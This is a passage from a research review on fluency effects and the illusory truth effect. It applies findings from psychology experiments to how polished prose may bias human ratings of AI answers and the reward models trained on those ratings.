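The failure also weakens the broader claim that contrast affects perceived truth. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that this effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Earlier studies by Vogel and colleagues, which mixed clear and faint statements, still support the effect, but contrast is now a weak basis for any claim about how people use ease of processing.

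In a 2009 experiment, Dechêne and colleagues tested some participants on a mixture of repeated and new statements and others on repeated statements only. Repetition made statements seem truer only in the mixture. It presumably made them easier to process in both cases, but participants who saw only repeated statements had nothing harder to compare them with.

In the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, ratings of repeated statements differed more from ratings of new statements than from their own earlier ratings. Relative fluency could also explain this. New statements may lose some credibility when they appear among familiar ones, which would widen the gap between new and repeated statements.

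Ye and colleagues compared mixed lists with separate ones across the literature. The average effect was g = 0.38 when each person judged both old and new statements, and 0.17 when one group judged only old statements and another only new ones. The difference is in the direction relative fluency predicts, but it was not statistically significant. The average for separate groups comes from just five effect sizes, against 361 for mixed lists, and its 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61, so the true effect for separate groups could be zero, the same as in mixed lists, or larger.

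### Photographs

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that comparison matters. Participants judged whether claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" were true. Some claims appeared with a related photo, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts, and others with an unrelated photo, such as a rubbish bin, or no photo. The photos didn't show whether a claim was true.

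The table combines seven of their eight experiments. The figures show how much more inclined people were to answer "true" with a photo than without one, with 95% intervals in brackets. If people say "true" half the time without a photo, a figure of 0.16 means they say it about 56% of the time with one, and −0.10 means about 46%.

| What each person saw | People | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
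|---|---|---|---|
| Related photos, unrelated photos and no photos | 628 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| One kind of photo and no photos | 381 | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Only one of the three | 602 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

Related photos made claims seem truer only when the same people also saw claims without photos. The difference between 0.17 and −0.02 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the remaining experiment, 65 students in a laboratory rated only false claims, on a nine-point scale. The students saw all three kinds of claim, and the average ratings were 5.25 with related photos, 5.11 with unrelated photos and 5.06 with no photos.

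It is less certain that the photos worked by making claims easier to process. In the laboratory experiment, people took about 0.3 seconds longer to respond when a claim appeared with a photo, whether related or unrelated, so response times do not show this effect. Newman and colleagues suggest that a photo may also help people find apparent evidence. For example, one person in a pilot test accepted the claim about macadamia nuts because they "kind of look like peaches". The researchers were also puzzled that unrelated photos made claims seem less true only when related photos were absent.

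Showing each condition to a different group can also hide a real effect. Someone who assumes that half the statements in a quiz are true may answer "true" about half the time, however plausible the whole set seems. Two groups would then give similar answers even if one found every statement more convincing. If this explains the similar answers, ease of processing affects belief even when people have nothing to compare, but the ratings don't show it.

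*Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015) measured both how easy simple drawings of everyday objects felt to process and how much people liked them. Each drawing appeared for a fraction of a second. In the first experiment, 32 people saw clear drawings and another 32 saw drawings obscured by visual noise. On seven-point scales, the clear drawings averaged 6.17 for ease and the noisy ones 5.32, but people liked the clear drawings no more than the noisy ones (3.77 and 3.92). When 33 other people saw both kinds, they liked the clear ones more.

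The first group noticed the ease and could report it, but did not like the drawings more. With only 32 people in each group, though, the study could not rule out that clarity increased liking by up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Forster and colleagues also cite a memory experiment in which ease had similar effects whether or not the same people saw both easy and hard items. Comparison may therefore matter for only some judgements.

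### Predictions for rating work

When people compare the two false answers about the seasons side by side, the smooth one should gain credibility and the clumsy one should lose some. If two answers are equally smooth, neither should have an advantage, which would also be true if people relied on absolute ease.

If the relative account is correct, raters who score answers one at a time should also give a smooth answer a higher accuracy score after a run of clumsy answers than after a run of smooth ones. Polish would then affect ratings more when a developer mixes the output of weak and strong models than when a developer collects ratings only for strong models. If nearly every answer in a batch is well written, good prose should hardly affect the scores, but an occasional clumsy answer should score badly.

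Raters also bring expectations from their earlier reading. Someone who has spent years marking school essays might find every AI answer surprisingly easy to read in the first week. As they get used to smooth prose, any boost this surprise gives to their ratings should shrink. That change would be hard to detect in a project that reports only averages over several months.

Showing two answers together could also weaken the effect. People often rely less on how easy a text is to read once they notice that the ease has an irrelevant cause, and a pair of answers that differ only in their prose makes that cause obvious. A second answer can also expose an error in the first. If one answer says the Earth is closest to the Sun in July and the other says January, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and may look it up.

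None of the experiments above used AI answers, and participants judged items one after another rather than two at once. To test the predictions, researchers could prepare polished and clumsy versions of several answers and check that readers understand both equally well. One group of raters would score the accuracy of only polished versions, a second only clumsy versions, and a third a mixture. A fourth group would compare the two versions of each answer directly. If accuracy ratings depend on relative fluency, the scores for polished and clumsy versions should differ more within the third group than between the first two. The researchers should also test what raters believe afterwards, for example by asking them when the Earth is closest to the Sun, because two groups could give similar scores while believing different things.

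### From a small bias to a reward gap

Suppose two answers make the same claims, and a rater's impression of the accuracy of each varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. Polish raises the average for one answer by d. If the random errors in the two impressions are independent and follow bell curves, their difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. The polished answer wins whenever this difference is above zero, so

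P(polished answer wins) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With a d of 0.37, the average effect of one repetition in the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the polished answer wins 60.3% of the time. With a d of 0.10, it wins 52.8% of the time. Neither value is an estimate for AI text, but they show roughly what a modest bias and a very small one would do.

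Rearranging the usual formula for a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns these percentages into differences in score:

r(polished) − r(clumsy) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The polished answer would score 0.42 higher in the first case and 0.11 higher in the second.

A gap of 0.42 matters most when raters can barely detect an error. Suppose a clumsy answer is true and a polished one is false. If accuracy alone were worth 1 point of reward, the true answer would lead by 0.58 and win about 64% of the time, compared with 73% without the gap. If accuracy were worth only 0.3 because the error was subtle, the false answer would lead by 0.12 and training would favour it.

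Training can also magnify a small gap between the rewards of two answers. The size of the effect depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. With the standard form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing the higher-reward answer rather than the other by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and a model starts out equally likely to write the polished and the clumsy version, a gap of 0.42 in favor of the polished version multiplies its odds by about 67, so the model would write it 98.5% of the time. A gap of 0.11 would triple the odds, and the model would write the polished version 75% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, and a lower β would make the change larger.

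Using a published effect size for d probably overstates the bias in a single comparison, because most of these effect sizes, like those in TED, are calculated from each person's average over many statements. Suppose ease raises ratings by 0.2 of a point, and the variance in ratings is 0.2 between people and 1.8 between one person's judgements of different statements. If each person judges 20 statements in each condition, the standard deviation of their averages is √(0.2 + 1.8/20) = 0.54, and d is 0.37. The standard deviation of single judgements is √(0.2 + 1.8) = 1.41, and d is 0.14. With the smaller d, the polished answer would win 54% of comparisons instead of 60%, and the reward gap would be 0.16 instead of 0.42.

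Assuming independent errors may instead make the estimate too low. A rater who is generally trusting, or who knows little about astronomy, may overrate both answers, and these shared errors cancel out when the rater compares them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2, and with a d of 0.37, raters would prefer the polished answer in 64% of comparisons. A reliable estimate therefore needs data from actual pairwise comparisons.

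### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Random errors largely cancel out when several people rate the same answers. The standard error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so the average of 100 ratings is ten times as precise as a single rating.

Adding more raters does not reduce a bias they all share. If polish raises every rater's impression by 0.37, it raises the average by 0.37, whether there are 100 raters or 10,000.

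Adding raters can make the outcome worse. Suppose a clumsy answer is slightly more accurate than a polished one, so unbiased raters would favour it by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The table uses the same formula to show how often a majority would choose the more accurate answer if raters judge independently.

| Number of raters | No bias | Shared bias of 0.37 towards polish |
|---|---|---|
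| 1 | 56% | 45% |
| 101 | 87% | 17% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large group of raters almost always chooses the better answer if the raters aren't biased. If they are, a single rater still chooses it nearly half the time because of random error, but a large group almost never does.

Some raters may distrust smooth prose, and their choices partly offset those of raters who trust it too much. Adding more raters, however, does not remove the average bias. Repetition, for example, makes statements seem truer to most people, so the biases in a random group would not cancel out. Hiring raters with different habits would help only if their biases ran in opposite directions.

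A reward model learns from many different pairs of answers, but adding more pairs does not reduce the bias toward polish if polish has the same effect in all of them. If the polished answer wins 60.3% of the time when the content is equal, 100 comparisons would typically give a 95% interval of about 51% to 70%, and 10,000 would give one of about 59% to 61%. The extra data would make the reward model's estimate of raters' preference more precise, including the part that comes from bias.

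A small experiment could easily find no significant preference for polished text, even if a reward model could learn that preference from a much larger set of training data. Researchers would need about 2,500 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52.8% preference at the usual 5% significance level.

Extra raters become useful again if developers measure the bias separately. Developers could show raters two versions of an answer that make the same claims, one in better prose than the other, and ask which is more accurate. Any consistent preference would estimate the bias, and developers could subtract it from the reward. But the correction might be too small if seeing the two versions together led raters to discount the prose more than they would with ordinary pairs.

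## Do knowledge, warnings and attention to accuracy protect a judge?

Hiring more raters does not remove a bias they share, so a developer might instead hire experts, warn raters about mistakes or ask them to concentrate on accuracy. In experiments on repetition, knowledge helps people reject false statements but does not protect them completely. A general warning that some statements are false seems to do little. People who judge whether a statement is true when they first encounter it are much less affected by its repetition later, perhaps because they remember their verdict.

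### Knowledge

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) mixed statements about things most participants knew with statements about things they did not, and found that repetition made both kinds seem truer. Psychologists had assumed that repetition affects judgement only when people don't know the answer, so someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would never be swayed by hearing "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" again.

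Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people combine knowledge with ease. In the ease-first model, the ease of a statement leads a person straight to the answer "true" with probability F. Otherwise the person searches memory, finds the relevant fact with probability K and answers correctly. If the search fails, the person guesses "true" with probability G. In the knowledge-first model, the memory search comes first, and ease matters only if it fails. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is therefore

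Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

In an invented example, people guess "true" half the time, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. K is 0.9 for known facts and 0 for unknown ones. The table shows how often people answer "true" to new statements and then to repeated ones.

| Statement | Ease first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
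| Unknown, true or false | 50% → 60% | 50% → 60% |
| Known and true | 95% → 96% | 95% → 96% |
| Known and false | 5% → 24% | 5% → 6% |

The models differ only for known falsehoods. Knowledge helps in both, and even in the ease-first model it cuts acceptance of a repeated falsehood from 60% to 24%. The dispute is about whether knowledge also prevents the increase in acceptance that repetition causes.

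The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, which suggested that people can rely on ease even when they know the right answer. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model, partly because that model's values of F and G cannot be estimated separately. For example, an F of 0.2 with a G of 0.5 gives exactly the same predictions as an F of 0.5 with a G of 0.2.

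The model's other problem was that it assumed knowledge helps equally with true and false statements. Someone who remembers that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day can match that memory directly to a statement that says so. To reject the statement that they sleep at night, the same person has to retrieve the fact from a cue that fits it less well and then notice the contradiction. Shechter and Klauer therefore let knowledge help less often with false statements. When they applied revised versions of both models to seven datasets from six earlier papers, neither was clearly better.

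Shechter and Klauer also doubted that participants in 2015 had known the answers, because a falsehood could count as "known" even if only 60% of people in a preliminary test got it right. They therefore ran an experiment with falsehoods that hardly anyone would believe. The 198 participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged the truth of 120, including true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. Repetition raised the number of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well, and none of the ease-first versions did.

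In a second experiment, 126 students in Germany read either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. One irrelevant hint was about the inventor of the steam engine. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but repetition had about the same effect after both kinds of hint. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better.

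These results favour the knowledge-first model but are not conclusive. Its predictions differed significantly from the data in the second experiment. Both models predicted a larger effect of repetition for false statements than for true ones, but the students showed the reverse. The knowledge-first model also had an advantage, because Shechter and Klauer gave it more freedom to treat knowledge of true and false statements differently. Repetition had a small but significant effect even on implausible falsehoods, so neither team found that knowledge removes the effect altogether.

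If good prose works like repetition, the two models have different implications for expert raters. If experts go by ease first, they could accept a smoothly written falsehood that they would have caught with a moment's thought. Hiring experts would then reduce errors but not remove the effect of polish, even on subjects they know. If knowledge comes first, ease would influence experts only when they don't know the answer. An astronomer would reject the false explanation of the seasons however well it was written, but might still rely on ease when judging claims about the history of the calendar.

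Experts also have to recall what they know while they are judging. Fazio and colleagues checked some participants' knowledge by asking them to choose between the true and false versions of a statement. Shechter and Klauer point out that this is easier than spotting a falsehood on its own, because the true version helps people remember the fact. A rater who passes a multiple-choice test on a subject may therefore still miss errors in a single answer. A pairwise comparison should make the error easier to notice if the other answer gives the correct fact.

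### Judging truth at the first encounter

Participants in all these experiments judge truth in the test phase, but their task in the exposure phase varies. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition depends heavily on the exposure task.

| Task in the exposure phase | Average g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether each statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
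| An unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |

When Ye and colleagues held other features of the experiments constant, judging truth at the first encounter reduced the illusory truth effect by 0.46 compared with only reading or listening, and by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task. Asking people to judge truth in the test phase does not by itself have this benefit, since everyone is asked to do so and most groups still show the effect.

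Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same contrast in two large online experiments with statements about invented brands. In the first, 527 people read 60 statements, did arithmetic for about a minute, and then rated the truth of those statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones (d_z of about 0.54). In the second, 519 people did the same but also rated the truth of each statement when they first read it. Their later ratings of repeated and new statements differed very little (d_z of about 0.06), and the difference was not significant. Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, but they recruited both groups from the same panel and used the same materials.

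One explanation is that people mentally tag each statement "true" or "false" when they judge it. If they can recall the tag later, they have less need to rely on how easy the statement is to process. Another explanation is that judging truth makes people notice how many of the statements are doubtful, so they stop treating familiarity as a sign of truth.

Bell and colleagues tested the second explanation by labelling statements as advertising or as the results of scientific studies. For half the participants, 60% of the statements in the exposure phase were advertising and 20% came from studies. For the other half, the proportions were reversed. If people were learning how far to trust familiar statements, repetition should have increased perceived truth less when most of the statements were advertising. The proportion made no significant difference in either experiment.

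The second experiment gave weak support to the idea of tags. Statements first labelled as advertising still received lower ratings in the test phase, when the labels were gone, but the difference was very small. Ye and colleagues also note that the benefit of judging truth early remains after researchers control for how well participants remember the statements, so memory may not fully explain it.

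The protection does not seem to last. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged truth at the start, but the effect of repetition still returned after a week. Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days.

A rater reading an AI answer for the first time has no earlier verdict to recall, so these experiments do not show that concentrating on accuracy would stop good prose from influencing the first verdict. In the first experiment by Vogel and colleagues, people who knew they would be judging truth still rated statements in clear print slightly truer. Judging accuracy early is more likely to help a rater who sees the same false claim in many answers. If the rater considers the claim carefully the first time, later repetitions on the same day should add little to its credibility.

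### Warnings

Experimenters sometimes warn participants that some of the statements are false. Ye and colleagues found that warnings did not significantly reduce the average illusory truth effect, whether they came before the exposure phase (g = 0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without) or before the test phase (g = 0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without).

Many papers do not mention whether participants received a warning, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate this for 162 of the 366 effect sizes in the exposure phase and 259 in the test phase. Because they also left out interventions designed to reduce the effect, their result applies only to telling people that some statements are false. It does not show that people would ignore an explanation of how repetition influences them.

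A stronger warning may work. Bell and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Jalbert and colleagues in which people were told that a fairly large share of the statements in the exposure phase were false. This warning substantially reduced the effect of repetition. According to Ye and colleagues, it helped only if it came before the exposure phase.

A warning can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which has nothing to do with the effect size d:

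d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of true statements that a person accepts, and F is now the proportion of false statements they accept. The function z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones before a warning, and 60% and 20% after it. d′ is about 1.1 both times. The rater accepts fewer false claims after the warning but also rejects more true ones, and is no better at telling them apart. To show that a warning helps raters, researchers would need to include both accurate and inaccurate answers.

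### Information about particular statements

People respond much more strongly to information about whether a particular statement is true. Ye and colleagues call such information a veracity cue and analysed cues given during the exposure phase. Repetition had an average effect of g = 0.43 without a cue, 0.70 when a cue had indicated that the statement was true, and −0.18 when a cue had indicated that it was false. The negative effect means that people rated repeated statements as *less* true than new ones if a cue had indicated that they were false.

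Some cues that a statement was false were more effective than others. The averages below come from very few effect sizes and do not adjust for other differences between the experiments.

| Cue that a statement is false | Average g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
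| An unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Feedback at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |

How much a cue reveals about a statement's truth probably matters more than the cue's form. In some experiments with unreliable sources, participants learned that everything a female voice said was false, so anyone who remembered that voice making a statement could tell it was false. The advertising label used by Bell and colleagues only suggested bias, and in their first experiment it made no significant difference to truth ratings. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the label "disputed" had little effect but the label "false" eliminated the effect of repetition.

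People may still show some of the illusory truth effect when they are given correct information. *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, describes an experiment published in 2018 by Unkelbach and Greifeneder, who gave participants advice about the right answer while they were judging the statements. Participants still called repeated statements true more often than new ones.

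A developer could apply these findings by attaching a note such as "January, not July" to the sentence it corrects in an answer about the seasons. This should help a rater more than a general reminder that AI models make mistakes. But someone has to check the claim before writing the note, so this works best for testing and training raters on answers with known errors.

### Cautions about style

A warning about style is closer to what raters of AI text need, because it concerns the wording of a text they are reading for the first time. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh weakened the rhyme effect by cautioning people to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

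This caution may have worked better because it named the irrelevant feature, whereas a warning that some statements are false leaves people to work out what might mislead them. The students in the 1999 rhyme experiment denied that rhyme had anything to do with accuracy, so they could hardly have corrected for its influence without help. The warning that removed the effect of legible handwriting in a later experiment was similarly specific. Participants in the rhyme experiment may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and deliberately rated the rhyming sayings lower.

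A rating guideline could borrow the idea by telling raters to judge the facts separately from the quality of the writing. But the instruction alone may not be enough, since the essay markers in the 1960s were told to judge content and still penalised spelling and grammar. The guideline might also need to explain that smooth prose can make a false claim seem plausible, and give an example of a well-written answer that is wrong.

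### Payment for accuracy

Ye and colleagues report that the effect of repetition persists even when people have a financial incentive to be accurate. Money can make people try harder, but that helps little if they don't know the answer to an obscure trivia question and cannot look it up. A bonus might do more for raters who have the time and tools to check a claim.

### Intelligence and thinking style

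Developers might also hope to choose raters who are less susceptible. De keersmaecker and colleagues looked for such people in seven studies with 2,196 participants, six with trivia and one with political headlines. They measured intelligence, the need for definite answers, and the tendency to think intuitively or analytically. Three of the studies used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers that people avoid by stopping to think.

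All seven studies found an effect of repetition, but none of these traits consistently predicted its size. The combined results of the three studies that measured intelligence were about 21 times more likely if intelligence was unrelated to the effect than if it was related. For the Cognitive Reflection Test, the ratio was about 8. People who scored high on a questionnaire on rational thinking showed a larger effect in one study and a smaller effect in another.

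The studies could have missed weak relationships because a score for one person's susceptibility is imprecise. In the first study, each score was the difference between a person's answers to ten repeated statements and ten new ones. If each answer had been an independent draw, chance would account for more than half of the variation in these scores, and a real correlation of 0.20 would appear as only about 0.13. Two later studies reduced this problem by using many more statements, but they measured only thinking style.

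Intelligent people may still make better raters, since they may know more or check more carefully. The results suggest only that they are about as susceptible to repetition as anyone else. The studies did not test whether they are also as susceptible to good prose.

### Hard-to-read print and careful reasoning

If ease makes people uncritical, difficulty might make them think harder, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems were in a hard-to-read typeface. Thompson and colleagues had trouble replicating the result, so developers can't rely on an awkward font to improve ratings.

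In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) suspected that the inconsistency came from the way accuracy had been measured. Counting correct answers can mix real skill with a general readiness to say "valid", so they used a version of d′ that also accounts for people's confidence.

Seventy-six psychology students read 64 arguments and judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Some of the valid arguments had unbelievable conclusions, as in "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk." Half the students read the arguments in bold black Courier New. The other half read them in a smaller, light grey, italic typeface that imitates brush writing.

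The hard-to-read print made the students less accurate. Their sensitivity (equivalent to d′) was 0.51, compared with 0.92 for students with the clear print. At these values, a randomly chosen valid argument would seem stronger than a randomly chosen invalid one about 64% of the time in hard-to-read print and 74% of the time in clear print. Accuracy fell both among students with higher scores on an intelligence test and among those with lower scores. The typeface did not significantly affect how much students favoured believable conclusions.

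Along with the failed replications, this experiment makes it doubtful that difficult print improves reasoning, but one experiment with 38 students in each group cannot establish that such print always harms it. Perhaps people who struggle to read the words have less attention left for the argument. A developer who made AI answers harder to read to encourage more careful ratings might therefore get worse ones.

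## Is polished AI text actually easier to process?

Polished AI text is sometimes easier to process than human writing, but not reliably. Its words tend to be easy to predict from context, but they are often longer and less common, and recent models use many constructions that usually slow readers down. Few researchers have tracked people's eye movements as they read AI text and comparable human text, so most of the evidence comes from properties of the text that tend to correlate with reading speed.

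### Predictable words

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose a sentence begins "The Earth travels around the", and the next word is "Sun" with probability 0.8 and "star" with probability 0.05. The surprisal of "Sun" is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.3 bits, and that of "star" is 4.3 bits. Smith and Levy found in 2013 that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same delay. If each bit added 5 milliseconds (an invented figure), "star" would take 20 milliseconds longer to read than "Sun".

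The usual explanation is that readers anticipate upcoming words, so an expected word takes less work to process. A language model writes by repeatedly picking words that are probable in context, so its text should have low surprisal. This is the best reason to expect AI text to be easy to read.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, tested this with news articles. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to rewrite 500 articles in its own words without adding or omitting facts, and it did so for 496. They then estimated how long people would take to read each version with a program trained on records of readers' eye movements, rather than having anyone read the articles for the study.

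| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal per token (a word or part of a word) | 2.95 | 2.76 |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted reading time for the article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites were more predictable, as expected. The surprisal figures probably use natural logarithms, in which case the probability of a typical token rose from about 5.2% to 6.4%. But the rewrites also used longer and rarer words, which take more time to read, and the predicted time per word rose by 1.6%. The predicted time for a whole article fell by 1.2%, but only because the rewrites were shorter.

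Both differences in reading time are tiny, and the difference per word may not be real. When Cekini and colleagues checked the program against real readers, its estimate for a text was off by about 15 milliseconds per word on average, more than four times the per-word difference here. Errors that affect both versions equally cancel out in a comparison, but the program was trained only on data from people reading human-written texts, so its estimates for AI prose could be consistently too high or too low.

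AI text looks less predictable by another measure. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, used more rare word combinations than people did. They measured predictability with a model that considers only the two preceding words, whereas Cekini and colleagues used one that considers much more of the context. "Insolation" seldom follows "seasonal" in ordinary English, but a reader who has already seen "seasonal insolation" twice in the same answer will hardly be surprised by it.

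Text that is predictable to a language model may be less predictable to a person. Clark and colleagues note that larger language models often predict human reading times less well than smaller ones do. Models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and they can refer back to distant passages without forgetting them.

### Rated quality and ease

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictability of 80 short texts, measured as negative average surprisal, with how natural people found them. Five people rated the texts from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (perfectly natural). Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with predictability, so more predictable texts almost always received higher ratings.

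This small check shows that predictability can serve as a proxy for rated quality, but it does not show that either one measures how easy a text is to process. The raters judged how natural the sentences sounded, which is a matter of polish, and nobody timed their reading.

The correlation is probably also weaker among polished texts. The ratings covered the whole scale, and one of the methods that produced the sentences could generate gibberish such as "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". Any sensible measure separates gibberish from normal prose. If the relationship were linear, and polished answers varied in predictability only a fifth as much as these 80 texts, a correlation of 0.94 would fall to about 0.48 by the standard formula for a restricted range.

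*LLM or Human?* (2026) used an automatic score to compare the linguistic quality of research paper abstracts. Abstracts written by people scored slightly higher than those rewritten by a model, and abstracts written entirely by a model scored lowest. The advantage in polish that people often credit to AI text may therefore depend on how well the human author writes.

### Dense but grammatical prose

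Clark and colleagues also counted constructions that earlier research had linked to slow reading. In conversation, most of the nine models stacked more nouns together than people do, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator". They also put related words further apart and more often dropped "that" from phrases such as "the job that you hate". All nine more often used verbs that normally need a living subject with lifeless ones, such as a problem that "bites".

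These constructions are all grammatical, so a text can be polished and still hard to read. "Axial tilt drives seasonal insolation variation" is correct, concise and professional in tone. "The Earth's axis is tilted, so each place gets more sunlight in summer than in winter" is longer, but most people would find it easier. In the short version, readers have to work out how the nouns fit together and remember what "insolation" means. If this kind of polish raises a rating, ease is unlikely to be the reason. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that needlessly complex vocabulary can even lower readers' opinion of the author.

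The comparisons with human writing are imperfect. Clark and colleagues compared the models' conversations with film subtitles, which are probably simpler than most written explanations, and the models' essays with good essays by school students. They also translated the AI text into Japanese and back to get a plainer paraphrase. The paraphrases had fewer rare word pairs and fewer verbs made from nouns, but machine translation tends to simplify style no matter who wrote the original.

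The differences between models are more convincing because every model received the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficulty, although only eight of the differences were clear-cut. Small models without extensive training in reasoning were closest to the student essays in their word combinations and choice of verbs. The difficulty of AI text therefore varies between models.

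Clark and colleagues suspect that dense prose comes from training models on mathematics and code problems, where a correct answer earns a reward even if it is hard to follow. They tested part of this idea on a small model that turned structured data into English sentences. When they penalised long outputs and did not discourage the model from drifting from its original style, it left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the sentence types it was trained on. People tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict, which helps the reader.

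This experiment shows that pressure for brevity can produce compressed prose, but not that this happened in the large commercial models. Training on human ratings is a less likely cause because it tends to reward longer answers. A developer could train the same model with both brevity pressure and human ratings, and its answers might then combine the tidy structure that raters like with sentences that slow them down.

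Training a model to be an assistant also seems to make its wording less familiar. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared how models continued the same human-written openings before and after this training. In all five genres, the passages that matched a large collection of human text word for word were shorter after training. If readers process stock phrases quickly, assistant training makes the text somewhat less easy to read in that respect.

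### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features that are easy to count. One of the best known is Flesch Reading Ease, in which a higher score means an easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Human writing often scores better than AI text on readability formulas. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) compared people's writing with that of many models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the human text had the highest Flesch score. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) also reports that, by a readability score, articles by language models were more complex and harder to read.

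These results confirm that AI text often uses longer words or sentences, but the formulas ignore much of what makes a text easy to read. For example, the smooth false answer about the seasons has 31 words and 45 syllables in two sentences, which gives a Flesch score of 68. The clumsy false answer has 29 words and 44 syllables in two sentences and scores 64. The scores are close because the formula doesn't account for grammar or word order, although anyone who reads English well would find the clumsy answer much harder.

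The formula also treats "temperature" as a hard word because it has four syllables, even though almost every adult knows it. It doesn't measure whether each sentence follows from the last or what the reader already knows. A model's step-by-step explanation of a difficult idea might therefore score worse than a person's explanation that uses short sentences but skips a step, even if the model's is easier to follow.

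### Readers' reports

People can find a text clearer even when its vocabulary is harder. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from research papers on language technology. The revised passages contained longer words and words that people typically learn later in life. Twenty researchers in the field then compared the original and revised versions of 200 passages without being told which was which.

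The researchers tended to prefer the AI versions for clarity (d = 0.38). One of the two statements measuring clarity was about reading the text "smoothly and fluently", so this is fairly direct evidence that the AI versions felt easier to read. Better phrasing apparently made up for the longer words, which these experts probably knew well. A person new to the field might have found the originals easier.

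The preference for the AI versions was much weaker for trustworthiness (d = 0.10) and not statistically significant, so even where polish made a text feel easier to read, it did little to make the argument more credible. However, this was a pilot study, and some of the prompts explicitly asked the model to improve readability or coherence. It therefore shows how readable a model can make a text when asked, rather than how readable its answers usually are.

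### Eye movements

Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, so researchers do not have to rely on readers' own impressions of ease. Readers usually look longer at words that are hard to process, though they may also look longer out of interest or to check something.

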